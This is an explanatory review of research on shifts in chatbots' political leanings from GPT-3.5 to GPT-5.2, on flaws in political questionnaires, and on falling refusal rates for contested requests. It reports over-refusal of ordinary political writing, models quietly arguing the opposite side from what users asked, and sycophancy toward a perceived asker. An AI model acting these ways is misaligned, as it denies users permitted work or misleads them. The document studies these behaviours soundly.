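The researchers used separate conversations and several accounts, which made it unlikely that one person's chat history had affected the scores. This doesn't exclude the influence of users in general, because OpenAI can use people's conversations and ratings to train the next version, and using a new account doesn't remove that influence. The researchers list interaction with users among the possible causes. Desmarais (2025), in *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds*, quotes their suggestion that models "continually learn and adapt based on user feedback" and may reflect wider political change.

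That suggestion is misleading for snapshots, because users can affect a model's politics only through the training of a later version. The researchers support the idea by noting that GPT-3.5 had more users than GPT-4 and shifted further, Gizmodo reported. But the two models also differed in size, training and update history, and comparing two models cannot show which of these differences mattered.

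The claim about training data is weaker still. OpenAI does not publish the data behind each version, so outsiders cannot compare changes in the data with changes in the scores, and their failure to find a link does not show that there was none. They know very little about the post-training data, which may matter most. Desmarais and Gizmodo both report that the researchers name changed training data as a possible explanation, which is evidence against reading the paper as having ruled it out.

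Another cause they propose, a change in OpenAI's moderation filters, seems unlikely to explain much. Filters block answers rather than changing "agree" to "disagree", so they could shift the average only by removing some answers from the count. The Political Compass statements are also mild compared with the material such filters normally block.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2

Liu and colleagues compared versions of the same two models. Two studies published in 2026 covered a longer period and compared model generations from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. They reached opposite conclusions about which way the models' political leanings had shifted.

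Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) set out a general method for such comparisons in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* and tried it on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. They requested dated versions and asked for opinions with several prompts. With only one prompt, a new version that reacts differently to a phrase such as "choose one option" can appear to have shifted politically. They also checked whether results on different questionnaires changed together, and whether the models could imitate a liberal or a conservative when told to.

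Across 4,000 generated answers, the newer versions appeared less left-leaning, although they still had what the researchers call progressive personality profiles. Liu and colleagues found a shift in the same direction. RC Trust, the research center to which one of the researchers belongs, was more cautious. Its *Tracking AI bias as language models evolve* (2026) says that "some newer versions" appeared somewhat less strongly aligned with certain political positions. That wording would fit an uneven path, in which one version moves toward the center and the next moves back.

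Levy Yeyati and colleagues also found an uneven path, but it ended further to the left. On 23 January 2026 they gave the official English and Spanish versions of the Political Compass Test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 through the API. The models had to answer with a number from 0 to 3 and did so at least 99.6% of the time, so refusals had almost no effect on the scores.

| Model | Economic, English | Economic, Spanish | Social, English | Social, Spanish |
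|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −2.77 | −1.72 | −4.15 | −4.24 |
| GPT-4o | −1.86 | −2.15 | −4.57 | −4.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | −3.65 | −3.34 | −5.20 | −5.77 |

Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the economic score moved 0.90 points to the right in English but 0.43 points to the left in Spanish. A study that tested in only one of these languages would have missed this difference.

The reason is that GPT-3.5 scored 1.05 points further right in Spanish than in English, a larger difference than the one between the two generations. Levy Yeyati and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval for this language gap at 0.57 to 1.51 points. They calculated it by resampling the statements instead of the runs, so it reflects how much the result depends on particular statements. They don't give a similar interval for the change between generations.

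GPT-5.2 was further left than GPT-4o in both languages, by 1.79 points in English and 1.19 in Spanish. Each model's English and Spanish scores differed by only about 0.3 points. For comparison, GPT-5.2 and a recent model from the French company Mistral differed by 1.56 points in English. On the social scale, each generation was more libertarian than the last in both languages. The change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 was 1.05 points in English and 1.53 in Spanish, well above the largest gap between the languages, 0.58.

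The researchers also ran the test in French, where GPT-3.5 scored 2.24 points further right and 2.51 points more authoritarian than in English. Its French scores were roughly −0.5 on the economic scale and −1.6 on the social scale, not far from the center, while GPT-5.2's were about −3.8 and −5.9. The newest model was the furthest left and the most libertarian in all three languages, but the measured change from GPT-3.5 on the economic scale ranged from 0.9 points in English to 3.2 in French.

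Levy Yeyati and colleagues conclude that part of the apparent drift in English-only studies reflects the choice of language. Their figures support this for the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, but much less for the change to GPT-5.2. They acknowledge that the translated questionnaire may not be equivalent to the original. But a flawed translation alone can't explain the pattern, because with the same Spanish text GPT-3.5 scored further right than in English and GPT-4o scored further left. The effect also depends on the questionnaire. On the IDRLabs test, for which the researchers devised their own scoring, GPT-3.5 was slightly further left in Spanish than in English.

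#### The effect of role-play

Each of these scores is an average over six roles that the researchers assigned in the system prompt. One role was neutral, and the others represented Argentine political traditions, including Kirchnerism on the left and President Javier Milei's libertarian movement on the right. The roles make sense for the researchers' purpose, which was to test whether language effects would persist under different political framings. However, the scores do not describe how the models answer an ordinary user, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know how the chatbot's own answers have changed.

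Some models also played the roles much more fully than others. In English, the economic scores of the six roles had a standard deviation of about 3.2 points for GPT-3.5, 7.4 for GPT-4o and 5.4 for GPT-5.2. A model that barely adjusts to its role will score close to its usual position in all six, while the average for a model that plays each role fully will depend mostly on which roles the researchers chose. GPT-4o's apparent move to the right in English may therefore mean only that it played a supporter of Milei more convincingly.

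The gap between languages also depended on the role. Averaged over all six roles, GPT-5.2 was 0.32 points further right in Spanish than in English, but in the neutral role it was 0.38 points further left in Spanish. A single statement contributed 0.36 points to the average gap, and the remaining statements nearly canceled each other out.

### Comparing the results

| Study | Versions compared | Questionnaires | Amount of testing | Direction of change | Size |
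|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado, reported by The Decoder | ChatGPT in December 2022 and January 2023 | 4 repeated in December, 15 in January | A few runs | Toward the center, then left again | 3 of 4 tests nearer the center, then 14 of 15 on the left |
| Fujimoto and Takemoto | ChatGPT in January 2023 (Rozado's results) and the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 | 7 | 20 runs of each | Toward the center | About 2 points on the Political Compass economic scale, almost none on the social scale |
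| Liu and colleagues | Earlier and later versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Political Compass Test | Over 3,000 tests | Right | Statistically significant, larger for GPT-3.5 |
| Aksoy and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 | Several, political and personality | 4,000 answers | Less left-leaning | "Somewhat" less aligned with certain positions, according to RC Trust |
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 | Political Compass Test in English and Spanish | 3 runs in each of 6 roles per language | Left and more libertarian from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 | Economic 0.9 points in English and 1.6 in Spanish; social 1.1 and 1.5 |

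The best-supported result is ChatGPT's position on the Political Compass, where different teams all placed its models on the libertarian left. The teams used both the app and the API, tested in several languages, and ran the questionnaire anywhere from once to thousands of times. But any fault in the questionnaire would affect all of these studies, and researchers have disputed since 2024 what it measures in a chatbot.

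The evidence for a rightward trend is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Rozado's December result disappeared within weeks, and the May 2023 retest mostly detected neutral answers. Liu and colleagues found a rightward shift of uncertain practical importance within two older models, and Aksoy and colleagues found one across model generations. *Changing Tunes*, which tracked models from three companies weekly for 36 weeks, also reports a small rightward shift.

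Liu's result and Levy Yeyati's can both be right. OpenAI could have moved GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 toward the center with successive updates and then released a new generation that started further left. Comparing only across generations would not show the changes within each one. Levy Yeyati's team also requested the models by undated names such as "gpt-3.5-turbo", which by January 2026 no longer pointed to the March 2023 version that earlier researchers had tested.

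The results of Aksoy and Levy Yeyati are harder to reconcile, because both teams compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-5.2. Role-play is the most likely reason they disagree. Five of the six roles in Levy Yeyati's average told the model to take up a political position, and newer models may follow such instructions differently. Prompt wording and the choice of questionnaires could also contribute. Levy Yeyati's team could test the role-play explanation with its existing data by comparing the three models' scores in the neutral role alone. If GPT-5.2 is still the furthest left there, the disagreement must come from the questions, the prompts or the exact model versions. If it isn't, the roles caused the leftward move, and the result tells us little about what most people see when they ask ChatGPT a political question.

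## 2024 to 2026: doubts about what political questionnaires measure

A chatbot's score on a political questionnaire only summarizes which options it picks under one particular prompt, though studies that found ChatGPT moving left or right generally treated the score as a measure of its leaning. Since 2024, several teams have shown that the picks depend partly on how hard the prompt pushes for an answer, which questionnaire the statements come from and who seems to be asking. If any of these effects differs between versions, the score can change while the leaning stays the same.

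### Forcing a choice

Most early studies told the model to pick one of the listed options, because otherwise it often wouldn't. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* tested ten models on the Political Compass Test without that instruction. Three of the four OpenAI versions never picked an option, and the fourth did so once. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, picked one for only 76% of the statements. The researchers then read 100 of the replies that made no valid choice. In 95 the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, in 63 it argued both sides, and in only six did it refuse outright.

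Next, the researchers added increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a warning that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 now chose an option for at least 81% of the statements, but the two GPT-4 versions still hardly ever did. Anyone who reports a Political Compass score for those versions must have found another way to make them choose, and the score may partly reflect that method.

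Wording also matters when a model does choose. The researchers changed only a word or two in the prompt's opening question. When they asked how GPT-3.5 "perceives" the statements, it scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social scale. When they told it to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. They had set the model's randomness to zero, so chance can't explain the gap. The economic difference of 1.7 points is slightly larger than the change Levy Yeyati and colleagues measured between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 in either English or Spanish.

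In the last experiment, the researchers removed the options and asked for a piece of writing, such as a blog post, that took a clear side. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when it chose from the list but mostly disagreed when it wrote freely. It never switched the other way. Two-thirds of the changes on economic statements moved it to the right, and 85% of those on social statements made it more libertarian. Free writing was somewhat more consistent, but GPT-3.5 still took both sides of 13 statements, depending on the type of text.

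These effects are large, but the rewording and free-writing experiments covered only GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, which had given the most usable answers. Newer models may give more consistent answers.

### Changing the questionnaire

The statements may also be flawed. The Political Compass Test comes with little documentation of how its makers chose or tested the statements. Some have little to do with politics, such as one about astrology, and others use loaded wording.

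In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 89 statements drawn from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey of social attitudes. They presented each statement in its original form, reworded, and changed to express the opposite view. With ten ways of introducing each statement and three runs of each prompt, this produced 88,110 answers, most of them free text. A separate program labeled each answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated.

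The researchers calculated net agreement, the share of answers that agreed minus the share that disagreed, separately for left-wing and right-wing statements. They then subtracted the left-wing figure from the right-wing one and divided by two, which gives a score from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with every statement scores zero.

No model clearly landed on the right. GPT-3.5 leaned left on both the Political Compass and the World Values Survey, but the Political Compass exaggerated its lean. GPT-4 was close to the center on both, with little difference between them. The gap between the two models was therefore wider on the Political Compass.

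The two questionnaires still ranked the models in a broadly similar order. Of the 55 possible pairs of models, about 44 came out in the same order on cultural issues (a rank correlation of 0.6) and about 47 on economic issues (0.71). Faulborn and colleagues say that their results do not discredit earlier research with the Political Compass, and the similar rankings support this. But two questionnaires can rank models similarly and still disagree about how far apart they are, and most claims about drift are about distance.

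The name of the Political Compass's social scale can also mislead. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models the Political Compass and two other questionnaires, one of which scores attitudes to authority separately from cultural progressivism. The Political Compass social score showed almost no correlation with attitudes to authority (r = 0.05) but correlated fairly strongly with progressivism (r = −0.64). A newer model that scores as "more libertarian" may therefore have become more progressive about sex or religion without becoming more skeptical of state power.

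A chatbot's habit of agreeing can also shift its score on this scale. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, judged that agreement is the right-wing or authoritarian answer to 36 of the 62 statements and the left-wing or libertarian answer to 20. Nearly all of the imbalance is on the social scale, where they judged agreement to be authoritarian for 25 statements and libertarian for 10. A version that agrees less readily than its predecessor could therefore look more libertarian even if its views had not changed.

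A questionnaire may also fail to predict how a model handles a concrete decision. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss voting questionnaire and found the familiar left-wing lean. Eight leading models then voted on 48 real Swiss referendums after reading a short official summary of each. Most agreed more with centrist and center-right parties than with left-wing ones, and a model's questionnaire position did not predict its votes.

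Eight models are too few to rule out a link, and some may have known the results of the 48 referendums, which took place between 2021 and 2026. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 47 of them. The finding is a reason not to assume that a shift on a questionnaire carries over to advice about actual policies, but it doesn't show that the questionnaire measures nothing.

### Who seems to be asking

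Language models tend to agree with the people they talk to, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether this affects political scores by giving six models the Political Compass Test and questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. They sometimes added the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

Without the extra sentence, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than Republicans on 70–77% of the 500 Pew questions that most divided the US parties. That figure fell to 14–43% when the asker was a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the asker was a progressive Democrat.

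Törnberg and Schimmel then asked the models which answer "the person asking this question wants to hear". When the asker's identity wasn't given, the models picked the Democrat-favored answer 75% of the time. When asked to describe the likely asker, they nearly always suggested a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the models' usual lean to the left comes partly from accommodating an imagined researcher who expects left-wing answers.

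The evidence that models adapt their answers when a user claims to be conservative is strong, although some models may have treated that statement as an instruction to answer like a conservative. The evidence about the imagined researcher is weaker. A model might default to attributing its own view to the asker, and the 75% figure roughly matches how often its answers were closer to those of Democrats anyway.

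A smaller test in the same paper is also evidence against a large effect. On 30 questions, Törnberg and Schimmel told the models that the asker was a retiree, a student or an ordinary American. The retiree and the ordinary American each moved the answers about 0.03 away from Democrats' answers, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican, and the student made almost no difference. If the models leaned left mainly to please a researcher, describing the asker as a retiree should have changed the answers more.

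Even so, accommodation can hide a change between versions. On the Political Compass, which Törnberg and Schimmel scored from −2 to +2, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had almost the same result when no identity was given (−1.12 and −1.07). When the user was identified as a conservative Republican, GPT-4o scored −0.50 and GPT-5 scored +0.47. A standard before-and-after test would have shown almost no change, although the newer model gave declared conservatives much more right-wing answers.

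### How stable the answers are

Other researchers have found more stability than these experiments suggest. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) asked GPT-4o and a range of open models roughly 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They compared answers across paraphrases, related questions on the same topic, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question.

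The larger models were at least as consistent as the 165 human participants. Across related questions, the large version of Meta's Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and people averaged 0.29, on a scale where 0 means full consistency and about 0.46 means a complete reversal. Moore and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found more inconsistency because they mostly tested smaller models.

That is a plausible explanation, and it gives some reason to trust tests of recent models more than those of 2023. But the average combines topics with very different scores. Llama 3 scored 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum. Political questionnaires contain many disputed topics like euthanasia, on which even the larger models may give different answers to similar questions.

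Sakhawat and colleagues tested a narrower kind of stability by running each questionnaire ten times per model. On the Political Compass, differences between models accounted for 90% of the variation in economic scores and 96% of the variation in social scores, so little of it was due to chance. But they used the same instructions every time, so the result, like Liu's repeated runs, doesn't show that scores would stay the same under another prompt.

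*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in conversation, using 20 political scenarios played out in several stages. Seven leaned left overall, and no model's average moved by more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale between the first stage and the last. The test wasn't multiple-choice, so that format can't fully explain the lean to the left.

Some researchers accept the criticisms but still defend the questionnaires. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) concedes that many of these studies have poor methods, but argues that the lean to the left must exist because so many of them find it. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass as a consistent basis for comparing models, partly because other questionnaires point in the same direction. Both arguments are reasonable about which way models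 lean, but they don't help much with drift, where the question is usually whether a left-leaning model has moved a point further left or a point back.

### When a model declines more questions

A model can seem to shift politically when it starts declining statements, just as easily as when it starts answering them. Suppose that in the spring a model answers all ten statements on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right): four at −2, four at −1 and two at +1. The total is −10 and the average −1.0. In the autumn it would give the same answers if it responded to every statement, but it declines four of them. The new score depends on which four it declines and how the researcher handles the missing answers.

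| Statements declined in the autumn | Average with refusals dropped | Average with refusals scored as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the spring result) | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| The four at −1 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| The four at −2 | −0.33 | −0.2 |
| Two at −1 and two at +1 | −1.67 | −1.0 |

If the model declines the statements on which it was furthest left, dropping refusals and scoring them as neutral both show a move toward the center. In the last row, dropping refusals shows a sharp move to the left, while scoring them as neutral shows no change. Neither method is reliably better, because both depend on assumptions about the missing answers. Dropping refusals assumes that the missing answers would have had the same average as the rest, and scoring them as neutral assumes that they would have been centrist.

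A researcher can avoid the guess by comparing only the six statements that the model answered both times. That would correctly show no change in every row, but it would miss a real change on the other four. The researcher can also calculate the lowest and highest possible averages. If the model declines the four statements at −2, its true average must lie between −1.0 (all four missing answers at −2) and +0.6 (all four at +2), so with 40% of the answers missing, the researcher can't tell which side the model is on.

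Researchers handle missing answers differently. Barmettler filled them in with the midpoint, while Törnberg and Schimmel left out the roughly 6% of replies they couldn't read as a choice. The formula in *Only a Little to the Left* keeps neutral answers in the total, which pulls the score toward zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the referendum questions in their main form, so Barmettler excluded it from the voting results.

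Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested Grok in scripted conversations in which a user revealed a view on abortion, asked whether it should be legal and then pressed twice for a direct answer. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Timoneda counted any reply that took no position of its own as a refusal, including one that only set out both sides.

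The many refusals, each scored at 5, hid a large change in the answers some users got from Grok. The overall average fell only from 5.10 for Grok 3 in February 2026 to 4.72 for Grok 4.3 in July. But when Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, it averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 with the same users, depending on how often they had pressed. Grok 4.3 was also more willing than Grok 3 to give conservatives an answer.

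Timoneda also calculated the lowest and highest possible values for how far each newer model's answers moved toward the user's side with each step along a five-step scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. GPT-5.5 declined only 7% of the time, and its true figure had to lie between 0.32 and 1.08 points per step, so it clearly adapted to its users. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 92% of the time, and its figure could have been anywhere from −2.55 to +2.59, because the few answers it gave are almost no guide to what the rest would have been.

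### What a flawed test can still show about change

These flaws don't affect all models equally, so they can distort comparisons between versions. If loaded wording pushed every model two points to the left, the error would cancel out when a researcher subtracted one score from another. In practice, the Political Compass exaggerated the lean of GPT-3.5 but not that of GPT-4, and GPT-5 adapted to a conservative asker far more than GPT-4o did.

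The best-supported claim is that a new version responds differently to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues found a rightward shift in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is good evidence for this claim because they repeated the same test thousands of times. The finding that GPT-3.5 leaned left is also fairly well supported, since the model stayed on the left under every paraphrase and on the World Values Survey.

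The size of a shift is much less certain. A change of a point or so on the Political Compass is no larger than the effect of rewording the opening question, so it is weak evidence of a changed leaning unless it appears under several wordings and on a second questionnaire. Aksoy and colleagues varied both the wording and the questionnaire, so their result deserves more weight than its modest size suggests. Barmettler compared 12 pairs of older and newer models on the Swiss questionnaire and found no general trend, with six pairs moving one way and six the other.

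Shifts in a model's score toward the center need the most caution, because neutral answers, refusals scored as zero and near-random choices can all produce them. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) interprets scores near the center mainly as a sign of weak political signal rather than moderate views. Shifts away from the center have fewer explanations besides a change in political leaning, but they can also occur when a model agrees less readily with statements or declines to answer those on which it used to be moderate.

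Comparisons between studies that used different prompts are even weaker, which rules out most attempts to build a timeline from published scores. A test that never varies the user's identity can't support a claim about users in general. For example, the same questionnaire given to Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 with no user identity could have measured both perfectly and still missed what changed for liberal users.

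## 2024 to 2026: fewer refusals of contested requests

Refusals distort political scores, but researchers can also study them directly by counting how often a chatbot declines to write about a contested subject. In 2025 OpenAI and Meta announced that their models would be more open on political and social topics. Independent tests mostly found that models had become more open, although OpenAI's changed less than some competitors'. Chatbots still often refused certain requests in 2026.

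### What the companies promised

On 12 February 2025 OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to "intellectual freedom", the principle that a model may discuss any idea unless doing so would cause significant harm. Under this principle, a model should still never explain in detail how to build a bomb, but it should answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully and without promoting an agenda. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes the document as calling refusal to discuss a topic "itself a form of agenda".

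The promise was only to discuss any topic, not to take sides or write whatever the user wants. A reply that sets out both sides of the abortion debate fulfills that promise, but a study like Timoneda's would count it as a refusal.

OpenAI also reported that its models followed the new document much better than its best system of May 2024. It attributed most of the gain to better training and some to the change in the rules. The announcement included no separate figure for refusals, so outsiders could not use it to check this promise.

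In April, Meta released Llama 4, a model that other companies can download and run themselves. Meta said that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen "from 7% in Llama 3.3 to below 2%", according to Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025). Meta also said that in less than 1% of cases the model refused a request from one side of a debate but helped with the opposing one, interest.co.nz reported.

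Meta presented these changes as part of an effort to reduce political bias. Its announcement said that leading models "historically have leaned left" on such topics, according to 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right*. Critics quoted by Axios saw the changes as an attempt to please the Trump administration. Outside researchers using their own prompts had found refusal rates in 2024 much higher than Meta's 7% starting point, which suggests that Meta's test prompts were fairly mild.

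Anthropic said in its technical documents that Claude Sonnet 4 more often answered ambiguous requests with general information, where its predecessor would have refused outright, and Google said in its own that it had worked to reduce refusals of harmless requests. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, welcomed these efforts but asked the companies to say which topics they test.

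### How training for safe answers works

OpenAI went further with GPT-5, released in August 2025, by changing what its safety training rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, published that month by seven OpenAI researchers (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), explains the method, called safe completion.

Earlier OpenAI models such as o3 learned to sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse. In the first stage of training, OpenAI gave a model a request, the company's written policy and an instruction to decide whether to comply. A second model removed unsafe answers. OpenAI then trained the model on the remaining examples without the policy text, so that it learned to apply the policy from memory. In the second stage, the model wrote new answers, and OpenAI rewarded it for correctly complying or correctly refusing.

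The weakness of this method is that the result depends on how suspicious a request sounds. In the paper's example, a user asks for the electrical specifications needed to set off a small firework charge remotely. o3 gave a full set of calculations when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused in one sentence when the researchers asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording.

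Safe completion keeps the two stages but changes both. In the first, the model learns to choose among a direct answer, general guidance that leaves out the dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the second, one grader scores the answer's safety and another scores its helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives.

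A question about the methods that car thieves use shows the difference. OpenAI's current policy allows a broad overview of well-known methods but no detailed instructions. With invented scores, the rewards might look like this:

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for stealing a particular car | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A one-line refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| An overview of common methods and how owners can prevent theft | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

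Under the old method, if the policy classed this question as a request for advice on wrongdoing, the one-line refusal would have received the full reward and the overview would have received none. Under the new method, the overview gets the highest reward. The detailed instructions get none, however helpful they are, because their helpfulness is multiplied by a safety score of zero.

OpenAI also changed its policy. It used to ask whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and it now asks whether the answer would make the harm materially easier to carry out. The model should still refuse if the user states an intention to hurt someone, even when the information is general.

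When GPT-5 received the engineering version of the firework request, it declined to give specific values. It referred the user to safety standards, the manufacturer's data and a licensed technician, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a small model that differed only in their safety training. They gave each version about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use and collected four answers per prompt. On prompts that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, the safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe answers than the version trained to refuse. The two were about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts. The safe-completion version was also more helpful. A comparison of o3 with GPT-5 on the same prompts gave similar results, but those models differ in many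 ways besides safety training.

The paired models are better evidence of cause than anything outsiders can produce, because only the company can train the same model twice and change one thing. The helpfulness result is a little weaker, because the researchers averaged helpfulness over safe answers only, so the two versions' averages cover different sets of answers. OpenAI also wrote the policy that defined a safe answer.

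Safe completion makes refusal rates harder to interpret. It replaces a refusal of the car-theft question with an overview, which lowers the measured rate. It also replaces a full answer to the firework request with a partial refusal that opens with "Sorry", which raises a count based on refusal phrases. The trend extends beyond OpenAI. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which proposes a way to make refusals more constructive, describes a growing body of research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. As partial answers spread, other refusal counts will have the same problem AI Watchman had with GPT-5.

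### The same kind of test in 2024 and 2025

The Future of Free Speech, based at Vanderbilt University, tested chatbots before and after these announcements. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024) used 28 prompts on lawful but controversial subjects, such as abortion, the origin of Covid-19 and whether transgender women should compete in women's sports. Ten prompts asked for arguments some people make for a position, and the other 18 asked for a Facebook post defending one.

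In August and September 2025 the team ran a larger version with 64 prompts, 24 for arguments and 40 for posts. It counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined or wrote the opposite of what the user had asked for. A reply that did the task and added counterarguments counted as an answer. (Mchangama later said in a talk, Big Think's *Even AI is self-censoring. Here’s why that matters*, that the first test used 268 prompts. The published report describes 28 for each of six chatbots, a total of 168, so the figure may be a slip.)

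| Company | All prompts refused, 2024 | All prompts refused, 2025 | Posts refused, 2024 | Posts refused, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude 2; Claude Sonnet 4) | 64% | 27% | 100% | 42% |
| Google (Gemini; Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 54% | 9% | 67% | 15% |
| OpenAI (GPT-3.5; GPT-5) | 29% | 20% | 44% | 32% |
| Inflection (Inflection-1) | 54% | – | 83% | – |
| AI21 Labs (Jurassic-2 Ultra) | 7% | – | 11% | – |
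| Alibaba (Qwen3-235B) | – | 47% | – | 60% |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek-V3.1) | – | 20% | – | 20% |
| Meta (Llama 4) | – | 5% | – | 7% |
| Mistral AI (Mistral Medium 3.1) | – | 5% | – | 7% |
| xAI (Grok 4) | – | 0% | – | 0% |

Refusals fell for all three companies across the two tests combined. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the whole drop came from the Facebook posts, because their models had already answered every request for arguments in 2024. Gemini refused three of those ten requests in 2024 and none in 2025.

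The drops in refusals for Anthropic and Google are too large to attribute to chance. If each year's prompts were a random sample of similar requests, a difference as large as Anthropic's would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries, and one as large as Google's far less often. A difference as large as OpenAI's would occur about four times in ten, so the test doesn't establish that OpenAI's models became less likely to refuse.

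The prompts are not a random sample, and they changed between the two years. The mix of easy and hard requests stayed nearly constant (posts made up 64% of the prompts in 2024 and 63% in 2025), so it can't explain the result. A change in topics could explain some of it, because the later test added subjects such as Marine Le Pen's exclusion from the French presidential election, which may lead to fewer refusals than abortion or race.

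The 2024 test used the free chatbots on the companies' websites, while the 2025 test used the API with the default models for paying users where a subscription existed. The API is unlikely to explain the drop in refusals, because the team also entered 12 of the prompts by hand in each chatbot's consumer version in 2025 and found similar refusal rates. But OpenAI's free GPT-3.5 was already behind its best model in early 2024, so the comparison partly reflects a move from a weaker class of model to a stronger one.

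The refusals in 2024 were also lopsided. Four of the five chatbots wrote a post in favor of letting transgender women compete, and none wrote one against. The results on banning abortion followed the same pattern. Claude 2 refused all 18 posts, so its refusals favored neither side. The 2025 results don't break refusals down by side, so it isn't clear whether refusals became more balanced as they became rarer.

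In 2024, ChatGPT refused eight of the 28 prompts, but the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to developers flagged only one of them. If the consumer app used a similar filter, most of the refusals must have come from the model itself, which fits the companies' claims that retraining reduced refusals.

In 2025, only the Chinese models refused requests for arguments, and all of those refusals concerned subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of Uyghurs. Neither company's models were in the 2024 test, so there are no earlier figures for comparison.

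### Answers that take the other side

The think tank distinguishes hard moderation, which is an outright refusal, from soft moderation, which shapes an answer without blocking it. An example of soft moderation is writing a post for a position when the user asked for one against it. Greene and Shapiro (2025) looked for both kinds in *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, a study done at Princeton University as part of the same project.

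Researchers took 50 headlines from 30 news sources in June 2025 and had language models turn them into 264 opinion questions. They then asked four models to answer each question both "yes" and "no", and to write a social media post for each side. The models did not outright refuse any of the 4,224 requests. GPT-4o judged whether each reply took the requested side.

Direct answers took the requested side more than 90% of the time, but posts were less reliable. When asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 argued "yes" 22% of the time, compared with 6% for Grok 4 and 3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One question was whether suspending a professor for online comments about Gaza would infringe academic freedom. Arguing "no" meant defending the suspension, but GPT-4o wrote that silencing educators undermines academic freedom.

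The judge agreed with human coders 89% of the time, so its errors could produce a fair number of false reversals. Those errors are unlikely to explain the gap between 22% and 3%, because the same judge labeled all four models. A better alternative explanation is that some models misunderstood the task. They had to identify arguments for an answer, write a post based on those arguments and avoid repeating the question. The answer was often an odd position, such as that event organizers don't always need to put safety first. GPT-4o and V3 were the oldest of the four models and may have been worse at following such instructions. Each model received each request only once.

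The Future of Free Speech described these findings inconsistently. Its press release, *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025), called stance-flipping "common", but the summary in its *That Violates My Policies* called the evidence for soft moderation "modest". "Modest" seems more accurate, since the effect was large in only two models and only when they wrote posts. The summary also said that outright refusal had "become rare", which was true of the questions drawn from news headlines. But Claude Sonnet 4 failed to do what the user asked on 27% of the think tank's own prompts, and GPT-5 on 20%. Those figures combine refusals with reversed answers, so we can't tell from them how much of the earlier refusing had turned into soft moderation.

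### SpeechMap

Two tests a year and a half apart can't show when a change happened. SpeechMap tests new models as companies release them. A developer using the name xlr8harder launched it in April 2025, according to AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All*. SpeechMap asks each model to write contentious speech, and a judge model labels every response as complete, evasive or refused. A model's score is the share of complete responses.

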